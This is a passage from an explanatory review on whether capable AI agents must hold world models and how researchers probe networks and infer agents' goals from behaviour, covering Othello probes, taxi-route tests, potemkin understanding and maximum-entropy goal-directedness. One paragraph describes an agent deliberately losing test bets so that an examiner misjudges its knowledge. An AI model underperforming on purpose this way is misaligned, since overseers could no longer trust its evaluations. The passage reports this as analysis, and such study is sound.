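The robot can do this even though it may never know which room it is in. The goals have no deadline, so it can wander at random and will eventually try the door as many times as necessary. No strategy does better than random wandering. The robot needs information only for its first move, when it places its bet, and it can win without ever finding out that it has won.

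The explanation depends on the goals being about the actual rooms. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if the goals are instead about what the robot observes. If every room looks the same to the robot, the best policy for such goals doesn't depend on the doors, so nobody can recover anything about the doors from the policy. Penalising slow robots might also make the result false, because wandering would no longer be optimal.

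The blind robot shows that the phrase "general agents contain world models" can mislead. It satisfies the theorem's conditions by betting correctly about doors that it can't find, but it would be very bad at delivering a parcel on time.

### Good performance on average

A low failure rate on every goal is a very strong requirement, and testing a sample of goals could not confirm it. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that an agent do well on average over a specified set of test goals, and it allows the agent to choose at random.

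The argument starts from how much a wrong bet costs. If one option wins with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, an agent that bets wrongly a fraction w of the time has a failure rate of

w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

For a bet with odds of 90 to 10, m is 0.4, and an agent that picks the less likely side one time in ten has a failure rate of about 0.09. An agent that tosses a coin on a bet with odds of 55 to 45 has the same failure rate. A low average failure rate therefore shows that the agent usually picks the likelier side of clear bets, but reveals little about how it chooses on close ones.

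From this Nayebi derives a bound on the average error of the recovered probabilities. One part of the bound shrinks as the goals get deeper, but another is always larger than the average failure rate, so deeper goals can't bring the bound below that rate. Under the 2025 theorem, by contrast, deeper goals can make up for any failure rate below 1. The difference makes sense, because an agent with a good average might know nothing about a few of the doors.

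Nayebi also shows that questions of this kind cannot reveal what would have happened if the robot had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose the doors from room 3 to rooms 2 and 6 each stick one time in ten. A sudden draught might jam both at once, or they might jam independently. The robot tries to go south and gets stuck. If a draught is to blame, it would also have got stuck going west, but if the doors jam independently, it would probably have got through. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so a robot can be perfect at every goal without knowing which case it is in.

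### What an agent has to remember

For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi defines the tests in terms of observations, which avoids the oddity of the blind robot. A test is a series of actions and a result the agent could observe, such as "move north and see a different colour". The agent bets on whether the result will occur, and its bet does not affect what happens.

To do well on these bets, an agent needs information about which results are likely, but its bets don't reveal the exact probabilities, because it bets the same way whether a result has a 60% or a 95% chance. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between the test and a lottery with known odds. If it prefers the test to lotteries with odds of 5%, 15% and so on up to 65%, but prefers the lottery at 75%, the probability it acts on must be about 70%. This works even for a test of a single step. Short-sighted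 agents reveal so little in the 2025 theorem because their goals provide no such scale to compare against.

The same approach shows that an agent needs memory. Rooms 2 and 8 of the robot's building are both grey, but going north from room 8 leads to room 5 nine times in ten, while room 2 has a solid wall to the north. Suppose the robot's memory doesn't distinguish the two rooms, and an examiner asks it to bet on whether moving north will get it into another room. Always saying yes loses every time in room 2, and always saying no wins only one time in ten in room 8, where yes would win nine. Any mixture of the two answers has an average failure rate of at least 44% over the two rooms, so a robot that does better must remember something about how it reached the room.

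Nayebi draws further conclusions by choosing different tests. One is that two agents must sort their past experiences into the same groups if they do well on the same tests and remember only what they need for confident bets. Another is that an agent needs an internal variable to track which of two lasting conditions it is in, if it bets well in both. One such condition might be a weekend when most of the inner doors are locked. Nayebi compares these variables to the functional role of emotions but makes no claim about feelings. The comparison still seems generous, because a robot could meet the requirement with a single bit that records whether it is the weekend.

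*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that works in several environments without being told which one it is in. Unlike the program in the umbrella example, which was told how often the council hosed the pavement, this agent has to work out such things from experience.

Suppose the robot is sent to one of two company branches that look identical from room 3. The best move from that room is south in one branch and west in the other, in each case by 10 points over any other move. If the robot always passes through room 3 and its total score is within 1 point of the best possible in both branches, it can choose wrongly there at most one time in ten (ignoring any discount for later rewards). Yamin and colleagues prove that its memory must then differ between the branches. With these numbers, someone reading the robot's memory in room 3 could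 guess the branch correctly at least 90% of the time.

A memory that contains only the words "first branch" would be enough, but nobody could reconstruct the doors from it. Yamin and colleagues say this too, and add a second theorem on when the memory does let someone reconstruct them. This theorem assumes that the memory is enough to predict how well the agent could do at certain probe goals, which measure what each action leads to at the next step. That is already close to assuming a world model, so the first theorem seems more informative.

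### Does such an agent have a model?

An agent that meets the conditions of the 2025 theorem has a world model, if a world model is any information recoverable from the agent that predicts how its environment changes. Critics called the good regulator theorem trivial because it counted a golfer's fixed putter as a model. The 2025 theorem avoids this objection because its agent must respond to changes in the environment. If the door between rooms 3 and 6 started sticking more often, the agent would have to change its bets to keep its failure rate low.

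But an agent can have a model in this sense and never use it. A robot's designer could give it a table with the right first move for every bet, but no way to combine the entries. Only the examiner would then be working out probabilities from the bets. Under Freeborn's account, the robot would get no credit for the examiner's work. Richens and colleagues accept this limitation. They claim that the policy encodes a model, but make no claim about whether the agent plans with it or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

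How much an agent must know also depends heavily on which goals count as general competence. Offering these bets is almost the same as asking the agent for the probability, so it isn't surprising that good answers contain it. Richens and colleagues can reply that the bets are made of ordinary parts, such as reaching a room and trying a door, and that an agent good at all combinations of those parts will be good at the bets. This is true under their definition, but most of what people want from a delivery robot is less demanding. A robot that wanders at random has no information about the building, but it will eventually reach any sequence of rooms, because the environment has no dead ends and the goals have no deadline. Its failure rate on all such goals is zero, at any depth.

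The theorem therefore depends on goals that require a particular result at the next step. Without such goals, even a long list of successful deliveries doesn't prove that the agent has a model. Deadlines would make ordinary deliveries more demanding, but these theorems don't establish how much an agent would then have to know.

Because the theorem measures success in the real environment, the examiner recovers an estimate of the real probabilities. An agent with false beliefs about the doors would lose too many bets to meet the condition. Richens and colleagues describe a variant in which the agent need only do well according to its own model, and the same procedure then returns that model, mistakes included. This would be more useful for predicting the agent. But the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, so it can't be used as evidence for either.

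### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

Few real environments meet the conditions exactly. A robot that falls down the stairwell can't get back, doors wear out, and people rearrange the furniture. Agents that work in offices or on the internet also see only a small part of what affects them. The extensions relax some of these conditions, but Cifuentes and Nayebi both still assume a finite number of states and fixed probabilities.

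Failure rates are also hard to measure. They compare an agent with the best possible agent, and a tester generally needs a model of the environment to know how well that agent would do. Testers have such a model in a simulation, but lacking one is a serious problem in the cases that interest Richens and colleagues most, in which an AI system becomes competent in a domain that people can't yet model. Richens and colleagues hope that people could extract the system's model and use it to check whether its plans are safe. The tester would have to establish the system's competence in some other way, for instance from its record on a set of test goals, and would then rely on an average, as in Nayebi's version.

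The number of questions grows quickly too. If the robot's state includes both its room and which of the twelve doors are locked, the building has 36,864 states, and the examiner would have to estimate more than five billion transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work. But their approach needs only the agent's choices, so an outsider could apply it to a commercial system whose parameters are secret.

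A more basic limitation is that the agent has to bet on its first move, before it has tried anything. A new robot that could deliver perfectly after exploring the building for an hour would do badly at these bets, because it would have to guess about doors it had never seen. People often value this ability to learn quickly, but the theorem does not establish what a fast learner knows when it arrives. Richens and colleagues argue that no agent can be general, in their sense, in a domain whose workings nobody can learn in advance, and they expect agents there to need to keep learning as they act.

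Flint's point that an agent might lose bets on purpose applies here too. A robot that knew exactly how often the door stuck could switch at k = 3 instead of k = 7, and the examiner would conclude that the door opens 30% of the time. The theorem would still hold, because the robot's failure rate on those bets would be far too high to meet its condition, but the examiner could discover this only by testing the door herself.

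## How do researchers test whether a trained AI system understands its domain?

The theorems about general agents show what an agent must know if it seldom fails, but developers can rarely guarantee that a trained AI system meets that condition, so researchers test such systems directly. They often start with small networks in artificial domains, such as a board game or a simulated solar system, where they know exactly what there is to understand. Some look for a model of the domain inside the network. Others check whether its outputs fit one consistent world, or whether a system that can state a concept can also apply it.

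### Reading the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Nobody can tell which moves are legal without knowing the colours of the discs on the board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of the squares played, with no information about the shape of the board or the rules. In games it had never seen, the next move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because another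 network trained without any of the games that begin with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

To find out what information the network represented, the researchers used a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. This probe classified each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only add up the activations with fixed weights, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7% wrong when it used activations from the best of the network's eight layers.

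The moves determine the board position, so a powerful enough probe could work out the position from any record of the moves, even if the network had computed none of it. Li and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. That probe got about 25% of the squares wrong, so most of the probe's success with the trained network must have come from what that network had computed.

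The linear probe's poor result depended on how the researchers had described the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) examined the same network and found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This description suits a network that has to predict moves for both sides, because the rule for a legal move is then the same whichever player is moving. A researcher who looks for the wrong description can therefore miss a model that is there.

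### Changing the board

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues tested whether their network used the board information by changing its activations partway through the calculation. For example, they might start with a white disc on square E6 and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe's output showed a black disc there and the same board everywhere else. They repeated the adjustment in later layers because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the original board. Then they compared the network's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

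Across 1,000 positions, the network's new predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged by the altered board, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors by the same measure. The method worked at least as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. Those positions can't have appeared in training, so the network must have been computing its moves from the board that the probe had found.

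This intervention changed the network's record of the current position. Similarly, if someone overwrote the room number in the memory of the delivery robot that works from a table, the robot would look up the move for the wrong room. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the network tracks the board and uses it, but it doesn't show how the network gets from the board to a move. The network does have a world model, though, because someone could add another move to the list and use the probe to read off which discs had changed colour.

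Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, from GPT-2 to the much newer Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy. The original result was therefore not specific to one network. The method is much harder to extend beyond games, because a researcher needs to know the true state of the domain to train a probe, and nobody can write down the full state of a legal dispute the way they can record the 64 squares of an Othello board.

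### Two routes to the same corner

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed tests that use only a network's outputs. They apply to any domain with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In such a domain, two histories that end in the same state allow the same continuations. The delivery robot can get from room 1 to room 5 by going east and then south, or south and then east, and it can go to the same places next either way. If two histories end in different states, some continuation is possible after one but not the other.

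That continuation may be long, so checking one move at a time isn't enough. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A program that identified exactly the legal moves in every position would have recovered the rules completely, but a nearly perfect score on single moves is only weak evidence that a program has learned them.

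Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi trips in Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering. On new trips, all three gave valid directions at least 96% of the time. The one trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

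For the same-place test, the researchers took two routes that reached the same corner and had the same final destination, and generated 30 continuations after one of them. The network passed if it also accepted all 30 after the other route, meaning it gave each turn a probability above 1%. For the different-place test, they took continuations that are possible from one position but not from another, and counted how many the network accepted only where they were possible. They also trained a probe to read the taxi's current position from the network's activations.

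| Training routes | Next turn legal | Position found by probe | Same-place test | Different-place test | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest** | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| **Shortest, with traffic** | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| **Random** | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The same-place test is strict, because a single rejected turn in 30 continuations counts as a failure. If a network rejected only one turn in a thousand, and continuations averaged 50 turns, it would fail on about 78% of the pairs. The network trained on random routes always passes when the continuations are one turn long, but only half the time when they are complete.

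Small random errors don't seem to explain everything, though. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of this network's routes, and found streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others on flyovers. When they instead took correct routes and relabelled turns at random, at the network's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real Manhattan.

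The last column of the table shows how often the networks still gave valid routes when random legal turns replaced some of their own. Replacing 1% of the turns reduced the shortest-route network's valid routes from 99% to 69%. A driver with a map would have planned a new route. The network trained on random routes still gave valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, even though it had failed the same-place test on half the pairs. For these networks, the different-place test better predicted how they would handle detours. Training probably matters too, since random routes include many odd turns, while shortest routes never include detours.

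These tests also distinguished between two Othello networks from Li and colleagues. The one trained on random games scored 98% on the same-place test, and 97% of its games remained legal when 10% of its moves were replaced. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on the same-place test, and 5% of its games remained legal.

Vafa and colleagues tested language models with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled who sat where, but scored only 21% on the same-place test. Most of the time, when two lists of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted some further clue after one list but rejected it after the other. The test only included models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't show how 2026 models would do.

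### From orbits to forces

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Newton's laws explained the ellipses and also let people calculate other things, such as the force between a planet and the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network trained on orbits can likewise go from predicting positions to using the underlying laws for other problems. They give a trained network a few examples of a new task and see how it fills in the rest.

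They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then trained it further on the forces in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the remaining forces poorly. A simple program with direct access to the true masses, positions and velocities predicted them well from the same amount of data.

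In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It returned a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. In one formula, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and did not depend on distance. When they applied the same search to the simple program's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

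Missing information about the planets' masses doesn't explain the network's failure in our own solar system, because Vafa and colleagues had scaled the forces on each planet so that its mass cancelled out. Without this scaling, the network would have needed the masses, which it arguably could not have learned from the positions because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit. For the larger test, they added two known forces from each test system to the training data, which in principle leaves only the distance to work out.

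Their interpretation of the five formulas is less convincing. They write that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but all five samples came from the predictions of a single network. If those predictions don't follow any simple formula, the search may just return whichever formula fits each sample best. The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't apply Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that it applied five other laws.

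A further experiment suggests why networks can predict well despite such failures. Vafa and colleagues trained new networks on Othello, then trained them further to report the whole board. The reported boards often contained mistakes but frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks seem to have kept what they needed to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest, much as Wentworth's robot has no reason to remember a door that doesn't affect any of its errands. Learning to predict moves also helped with other questions. A transformer trained this way first could learn to judge which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

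Vafa and colleagues also cite a 2024 analysis of an Othello network whose internal calculations looked like a "bag of heuristics". That finding fits Freeborn's fractured understanding hypothesis and is compatible with the intervention results of Li and colleagues, because a network can keep an accurate record of the board using many local rules.

The researchers tried a small version of the force test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the numbers were forces. The models may therefore have failed to recognise the problem as one about gravity, which is different from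 being unable to use Newton's law.

*From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026) still took the orbit network's failure as its starting point and called the cause unclear. It doesn't show how the language models of 2026 would do on the prompt given to o3. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study, though, in which another neural network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

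### Stating a concept and applying it

A language model can recite Newton's law and explain it well without understanding it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The title refers to Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because a person can misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and the mistakes follow a pattern. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer all correctly. If a language model can misunderstand haikus in ways that people don't, it may pass the keystone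 and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94% of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. They failed about 40% of the time when asked to write an example, and about as often when asked to edit one. When deciding whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The published error rate for this task is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

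They also checked whether each model's responses were consistent. A model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate query. GPT-4o's classification conflicted with what it had written 32% of the time, and o3-mini's less than 2%. In another test, a model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them (sometimes with deliberate slight errors), and then graded the answers. o3-mini's grades were inconsistent with its answers 33% of the time, and GPT-4o's 23%. Because the tests rank these two models in opposite order, they probably don't measure the same weakness.

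### What do the mistakes prove?

Even with a human student, a teacher might not accept a definition as proof of understanding, because a student can memorise the quadratic formula without being able to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues tested a stricter requirement, in which models had to make several correct classifications as well as give the definition. Models that met it were only slightly more likely to get ten further classifications right.

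The tasks may also be difficult for people. For the psychological concepts, the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists supplied the correct answers. Someone could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still disagree with an expert about a particular post. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. Scores on the same tasks from people who had defined the concepts correctly would be more convincing.

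Mancoridis and colleagues also use a very strict formal definition, under which a single wrong answer shows that a model has the wrong interpretation. Few people would meet that standard for a concept such as slant rhyme. It seems better to treat the error rates as a matter of degree and ask what they predict. An exam score still predicts how a model will do on more questions of the same kind, as the researchers accept. But for the seven models they tested, a correct definition of a concept was a poor guide to whether the model would apply it correctly.

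The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the study with 2026 models. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but their higher exam scores can't establish that, because the study challenges this use of exam scores.

### When the tests disagree

Two tests give very different results for the taxi network trained on shortest routes. A probe recovers the taxi's position from the network's activations 91% of the time, but the network treats two routes to the same corner as equivalent only 10% of the time. Both results could be correct if the network computes the position but the route already taken also affects which turns it treats as possible. Part of the gap may also arise because the second test used random routes, which are unlike any in this network's training data. Researchers could test whether the network uses the position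 information by changing it in the activations. If the network's directions stay the same, it is not using that information.

Chen and colleagues describe the Othello result as evidence for model-based understanding and the taxi result as a challenge to it, although the taxi tests examine only outputs. On a model-based account, inconsistent outputs are indirect evidence that the network has no accurate internal map. On an ability-based account, coping with detours is part of understanding the streets of Manhattan, so the network's usual failure to do so is direct evidence against understanding, without any inference about a map.

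The delivery robot with the table of 294,912 entries would pass most of these tests. A probe would find the robot's current room in its memory, and changing that record would change its next move. The robot would also treat any two routes to the same room alike, because the entries in its table don't depend on the route it took. But it would fail the kind of test used on the orbit network. Given the distances from a few rooms to the stairwell, it could not work out the distances for the others, whereas the robot with the floor plan would need only a short program to do so. This difference doesn't matter to an owner who wants parcels delivered in the same nine rooms, but it does if she plans to give the robot a new job.

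## How can an agent's goals be identified from its behaviour?

An accurate floor plan isn't enough to predict where a robot will go; an observer also needs to know the robot's goal. An engineer who set the goal can report it, but training can give an AI system a goal that nobody chose, which then has to be inferred from the system's behaviour. Most methods for doing this start from Daniel Dennett's intentional stance.

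### Three ways to predict a robot

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. An observer who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. For the delivery robot, she would have to calculate the currents in its circuits and the friction on its wheels. An observer who takes the design stance assumes that the robot works as its designers intended, so she can predict from the manual that it will head for its charger when the battery is low.

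From the intentional stance, she treats the robot as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given where it has been and what its camera has detected, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then she predicts that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

The later strategies save work because the observer can predict where the robot will end up without knowing anything about its wiring. But they rely on more assumptions. Predictions based on the manual fail if a wire has come loose, and predictions based on the intentional stance fail if the robot chooses badly.

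An observer can identify a robot's unknown goal by asking which goals would make its moves sensible. If the robot goes from room 1 through room 2 to room 3, it could be heading for room 3, 6 or 9. If it then finds the next door locked and turns back to go through room 5, its goal wasn't room 3. The observer can test the remaining two possibilities by watching whether the robot stops in room 6.

### Real patterns

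The intentional stance is only worth taking when it helps predict a system's behaviour. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the ground, but Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) argue in *Agents and Devices* that this supposed desire doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict its path directly.

Dennett argued in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns" that a pattern is real if it shortens the description of some data, whether or not anyone has found it. On this view, agency can depend on what helps an observer and still exist whether or not she chooses to look for it.

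Dennett had earlier imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker from physics alone. They would still miss that she could have placed the same order through many different movements, such as speaking on the telephone or typing. Someone who knows that she wants the shares can predict the purchase without knowing which movements she will make.

Real patterns in behaviour can have exceptions. One observer may prefer a simple description with many errors and another a complicated description with few, and both may predict much better than chance. Dennett accepted that two quite different sets of beliefs and desires might fit a person equally well, with no further fact to determine which was correct. On his view, there may be no single right answer about someone's goal, even though the patterns are real.

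### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right", and an agent by the goal it pursues. An observer who initially considers both equally likely can then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)).

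They tested this on paths through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, each move depended on the type of square in front and the last move, which allows about 10^14 rules. There were only four agent hypotheses, one for each balloon. Both kinds allowed for some errors. A path towards a balloon favours the agent explanation because the four goals give fairly definite predictions, while the probability of the device explanation is spread over so many rules.

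| Behaviour | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| **Circling for 25 steps** | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| **Going straight to a balloon** | agent | 940 to 1 |
| **Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36** | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| **Moving at random for 100 steps** | device | 12 to 1 |

When only two explanations are compared, the odds can favour one even though both are poor, as in the last row. Giving the four directions equal probability at every step would have predicted the random moves better than either explanation did.

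The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer includes. On one path, the system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. When agents had to keep the same goal, the observer strongly favoured the device explanation. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the observer favoured the agent explanation by an even larger margin.

This method doesn't require an agent to plan. One of the neural networks in the Go-playing program AlphaGo can play well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the set temperature".

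### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that the comparison between agents and devices considers only what a system actually does. It could therefore mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and so was optimal for stopping the water. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent under this definition because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on this definition.

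Their main example is a mouse on ice with a square on its left and another on its right. One time in four, it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, so right is the better choice. An experimenter could make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the opposite side three times in four, and give it enough trials to discover this. If the mouse wants the cheese, it should start choosing left. It should also switch if the experimenter leaves the ice alone and usually puts the cheese on the left.

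The experimenter can also find out whether the mouse wants to be on the right for its own sake. She gives it cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up, and then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts to the ice, it wanted to be on the right only to get cheese.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it doesn't adapt if an electrician connects it to a cooling unit. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most trained AI systems the same way. A policy that no longer learns won't adapt if the effects of its actions change, but training in the changed environment would have produced a different policy.

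Whether the training process is counted as part of the system can matter for safety. Some researchers proposed training a recommendation system to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its users, so that it would have no incentive to change their opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of real clicks. If people's opinions responded differently to recommendations, those records would differ, and so would the user model and the recommendations of the system trained with it. Together, the system and its training process would therefore still influence opinions in a goal-directed way.

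The method is proven to find the right decisions and goals if every agent always chooses optimally and knows about each change the experimenter makes. Without that knowledge, a system that wants the cheese could look like one that doesn't. The results also depend on which changes the experimenter makes. The delivery robot with 294,912 table entries adapts to any locked door, but it would drive the wrong way if someone rewired its motors to swap north and south. The robot with the floor plan would do the same unless it could learn how its motors worked.

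### A goal for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which combinations of goals and beliefs an observer could attribute to a system if she knew how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Each combination consists of an imagined environment, which represents the system's beliefs, and a definition of success, which represents its goals. A combination fits the system if no other behaviour would have a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

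They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, if success is equally likely whatever the system does, all behaviour is optimal. Any deterministic system also has an interpretation that makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The observer can say the system believes that doing anything else would permanently ruin its chances. A system that acts partly at random has no interpretation that makes its behaviour the only optimal one, because random behaviour is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, each of which would also have to be optimal.

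This is a serious problem for detecting agents purely by whether their behaviour fits some goal. McGregor and colleagues call their result, in a sense, a "no-go theorem" that approaches such as the comparison of agents and devices have to overcome. In the balloon experiments, Orseau and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only four goals and assuming that the system knew the grid. McGregor and colleagues have no general way to rank interpretations, and they acknowledge that this leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others.

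Goals are hard to identify partly because different combinations of beliefs and desires can produce the same behaviour. If the delivery robot drives past its charger with a nearly empty battery, it may not want to recharge, or it may want to but believe that the charger is broken. An observer can't tell which from its behaviour at that moment, so she usually has to make assumptions about its beliefs before she can infer its goal.

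Beliefs that predict an agent's behaviour well may not match the agent's evidence. Suppose a woman thinks she probably locked her front door but can't remember doing it. She goes back and turns the key anyway, because this only makes a difference if she forgot the first time. An observer could predict this by attributing to her the belief that the door is unlocked. McGregor and colleagues prove that an observer can always update the attributed beliefs in this way, by taking account of what the agent has observed and assuming that it hasn't yet succeeded.

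### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) aim to measure how much a particular goal helps an observer predict a system's behaviour. They see several advantages over the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, which only classifies systems as agents or non-agents and requires someone to label some of the variables as mechanisms first. In an example with a mouse on ice, the slipperiness of the ice is one such variable, and the same mouse can count as an agent with these labels but not without them.

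Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), starts from a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how desirable it is. An observer calculates MEG in four steps:

1. Choose which of the system's decisions to explain, and a utility function that represents the suspected goal.
2. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it.
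3. From these policies, choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
4. Compare its predictions with those of someone who considers all the available actions equally likely.

In symbols, if π is the system's policy and Q is the set of policies from the second step,

MEG(π) = max over q in Q of E[ Σ ( log q(a | s) − log(1/N) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions, a is the action it takes in situation s, N is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

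The second step covers every level of competence, so a clumsy agent can still score above zero. Using the most random policy at each level avoids assuming anything about the agent beyond how successful it is. For a single decision, these policies choose each action with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action).

The number β measures how rational the agent is. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. In a longer task, the value of an action also includes the utility that an agent with the same β would go on to achieve. The algorithm raises β if the real system achieves more utility than the model and lowers it if the system achieves less, until the two match.

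### A robot with two choices

Suppose a robot reaches a junction with a charger at one end of the corridor. The charger is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a lamp indicates which. The robot turns the right way 90% of the time. If reaching the charger has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of 0, different values of β give these scores:

| β | Predicted chance of reaching the charger | Score in bits |
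|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.40 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.40 |

The best score is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits,

so this is the robot's MEG. A prediction of 98% scores lower because it makes the robot's mistakes much more surprising. A robot that ignores the lamp and turns at random scores 0, and one that always reaches the charger scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give smaller numbers. Their example is a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its score of 0.19 is equal to 0.28 bits.

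A robot that turns away from the charger 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, with β at −2.2. One that always avoids the charger gets the maximum of 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a system's performance is to be accidental, and that reliably missing a charger isn't accidental. They suggest that anyone who prefers a negative score for avoidance could multiply MEG by −1 whenever the system does worse than a random one. Without this correction, the score alone doesn't distinguish a robot that seeks people out from one that avoids them.

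The definition also implies that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect, and that doubling every utility doesn't change its score. And if the robot can affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, and could have any goal about either day, the definition makes it at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's outcome as towards next week's. An observer therefore needn't wait until next week for evidence, but she may not be able to tell whether the robot wants tomorrow's outcome for its own sake.

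### Hitting a larger target

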